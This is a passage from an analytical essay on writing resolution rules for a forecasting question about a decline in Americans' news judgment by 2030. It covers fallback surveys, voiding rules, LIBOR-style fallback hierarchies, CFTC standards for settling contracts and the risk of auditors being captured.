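A weak backup limits how useful the trigger can be. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with one damaged survey, the record wrongly showed No for 45 harms. Suppose the auditors catch 30 of these errors. If the platform voids those questions, the best-scoring forecast rises only from 14.5% to 15.1%, though people who expected the harm avoid 30 undeserved bad scores. If Survey B settles all 30 correctly, the forecast rises to 18.2%.

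A working backup also limits the damage from false alarms, because disqualifying Survey A by mistake would matter little if Survey B gave nearly the same result.

### When both surveys fail

The ISDA (2021) supplement has separate rules for a LIBOR rate that is late and one that has been permanently discontinued. If the sterling rate didn't appear on screen by 11:55 a.m., the parties first looked for it elsewhere. If it still hadn't appeared by 4 p.m., they used a rate recommended by the administrator or, if there was none, by the administrator's supervisor. The person calculating the payments could choose a reasonable alternative only if neither had recommended a rate.

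If the original rate ended permanently, the contract moved to a rate based on SONIA, an average of overnight interest rates that the Bank of England administers. If the published version of that rate also ended, the contract fell back in turn on SONIA itself with an adjustment, an officially recommended successor to SONIA, and the Bank of England's main policy rate, also adjusted. The list starts with the closest substitute and ends with the one most likely to survive. The policy rate is a crude measure of what banks pay to borrow, but the Bank will almost certainly continue to set one.

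Nothing so durable exists for news judgment. A panel of experts could give a verdict, but after four years of using AI the panel might have the same problem as the public. It seems better to wait and then stop:

> If both surveys fail, the platform waits until 31 December 2031 for either team to repeat its test. If neither does, the platform voids the question and publishes the reasons each survey failed.

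Waiting would have helped after a government shutdown like the one in 2025, but a test in late 2031 would measure a slightly different public, using slightly older headlines.

The author could instead count total data loss as Yes. With two independent surveys and the failure rates used above, the best-scoring forecast would then be 30.2%, almost exactly what the forecaster believes. But as with a single survey, this rule works only because the harm causes nearly all the losses in the example. It would also give anyone who had bet on Yes a reason to sabotage the surveys.

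Voiding leaves readers with a forecast that is too low, so they need a companion question:

> Question 3: Will the platform void Question 1 because both surveys failed?

The platform can answer this from its own records even if both surveys have collapsed. If *p* is the forecast for Question 1 and *c* is the forecast for Question 3, then:

Lowest chance of a real fall = *p*(1 − *c*)

Highest chance of a real fall = *p*(1 − *c*) + *c*

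The first line counts every voided case as No, and the second counts every one as Yes.

| Surveys | Question 1 | Question 3 | Range for a real fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 18.4% | 18.5% | 15.0% to 33.5% |
| Two, usually failing together | 19.7% | 16.3% | 16.5% to 32.8% |
| Two, independent | 24.4% | 7.7% | 22.5% to 30.2% |

A government department that planned to act at 25% could see from the last row that 24.4% was near the bottom of the range. The ranges still depend on the surveys being accurate when they are published. They also depend on good answers to Question 3, and experts on misinformation may know very little about survey funding.

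### Standards for exchanges

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has long had to judge whether a price series is good enough to settle contracts in cash. Its Core Principle 3 restricts exchanges to contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Under the CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*, an older document, the price series should be "reliable, acceptable, publicly available, and timely". Under rules the CFTC published in 2012, an exchange must also keep checking after trading begins that the method behind an index is still appropriate.

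These tests make a good checklist even for a forecasting platform that the CFTC doesn't regulate:

| Standard | What the rewritten question offers | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Two surveys, each with its own result from 2026 | Both need people who are willing to take part |
| Acceptable | Terms and auditors that forecasters can examine first | Some readers will distrust any expert |
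| Publicly available | Data and code in two archives | Nobody outside can check the 2030 headlines beforehand |
| Timely | A result by March 2031 | It could slip to the end of the year |
| Hard to manipulate | Random selection of participants and encrypted headlines | The organisers know the headlines |
| Checked over time | Three auditors | They act only at the end |

The last weakness is partly deliberate. The CFTC expects exchanges to amend a contract's terms if necessary when its index becomes distorted, but a forecasting platform that did this in 2029 would change the meaning of forecasts people had already made. A small trial run of both surveys in 2028 would be safer. It would leave the question unchanged, and the organisers could detect falling response rates while they still had time to recruit more people.

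A contract can pass the checklist without anyone else having checked it. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for comments, confirms that the manipulation standard covers contracts on events. But exchanges can certify their own contracts and send the paperwork as little as one business day before trading. They certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with an average of about five a year from 2006 to 2020.

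Newer rules may put more weight on how contracts settle. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Events Contracts on Prediction Markets* says the CFTC's June 2026 proposal listed "settlement integrity deficits" among the risks the agency would consider when deciding whether a contract was against the public interest. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December 2026. The rule concerns contracts on particular activities, which by law include war, terrorism and gaming. Americans' ability to judge news probably isn't one of them, so an exchange that listed Question 1 would mainly have to satisfy the older standards.

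### Captured auditors, long rules and old headlines

A trigger creates a new target for manipulation. Someone who wanted to get rid of Survey A could persuade its members to use AI agents until the auditors disqualified it, but this would be slow and expensive with a panel that chooses its own members. Pressuring three auditors would be easier. Argentina's government silenced most of its independent economists with fines, and it could have done the same to anyone it suspected of planning to disqualify INDEC's figures.

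Requiring two votes out of three helps if the auditors are hard to pressure together. If each independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least two are captured is 2.8%. If one government can pressure all three at once, that chance is still 10%. At least one auditor should therefore live abroad, and preferably two. The LIBOR declaration went as planned, but it was one case involving a regulator with a staff and a budget, so it can't show how well three part-time auditors would resist pressure.

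Long rules can also cause the arguments they are meant to prevent. ISDA's supplement runs to more than 100 pages, and the London court case over Argentina's GDP-linked securities depended on how to apply one formula. But short rules can leave gaps. Polymarket's market on October 2025 inflation named its source but had no provision for the report never being published. A clause is probably worth adding if it covers a failure that has already happened to a similar source. Question 1 and its clauses come to roughly 200 words.

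The author could find some of the ambiguities by writing ten hypothetical outcomes, such as one in which Survey B publishes a day late or an auditor resigns, and asking 20 readers how the question should resolve in each. Any clause they disagreed about would need rewriting. AI models could do the same test very cheaply. But testing won't prevent disputes that come from later events.

The objection about fixed tests is harder to answer. By 2030 many Americans may get their news from video or an AI assistant and rarely judge a headline. Their average score on headlines from 2026 could stay at 65% while they believed fake videos every day. Question 1 would resolve No, and both surveys would have worked as intended.

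A fourth question could follow the news as it changes:

> Question 4: Will the average score on a news test be at least 10 percentage points lower in October 2030 than in December 2026? The test in each survey will be made from news items, including videos, that were popular in the three months before that survey.

The fresh test is closer to what people care about, but it depends on fact-checkers in 2030, and its scores could fall just because the fakes had improved. The two tests are therefore more useful together. If only the fresh test showed a large fall, the likely cause would be better fakes or new kinds of media. If both did, people would probably have become worse at judging news. If fact-checkers in 2030 could no longer agree on what was true, the platform would have to void Question 4, but Question 1 could still resolve, though it covers only headlines from 2026.
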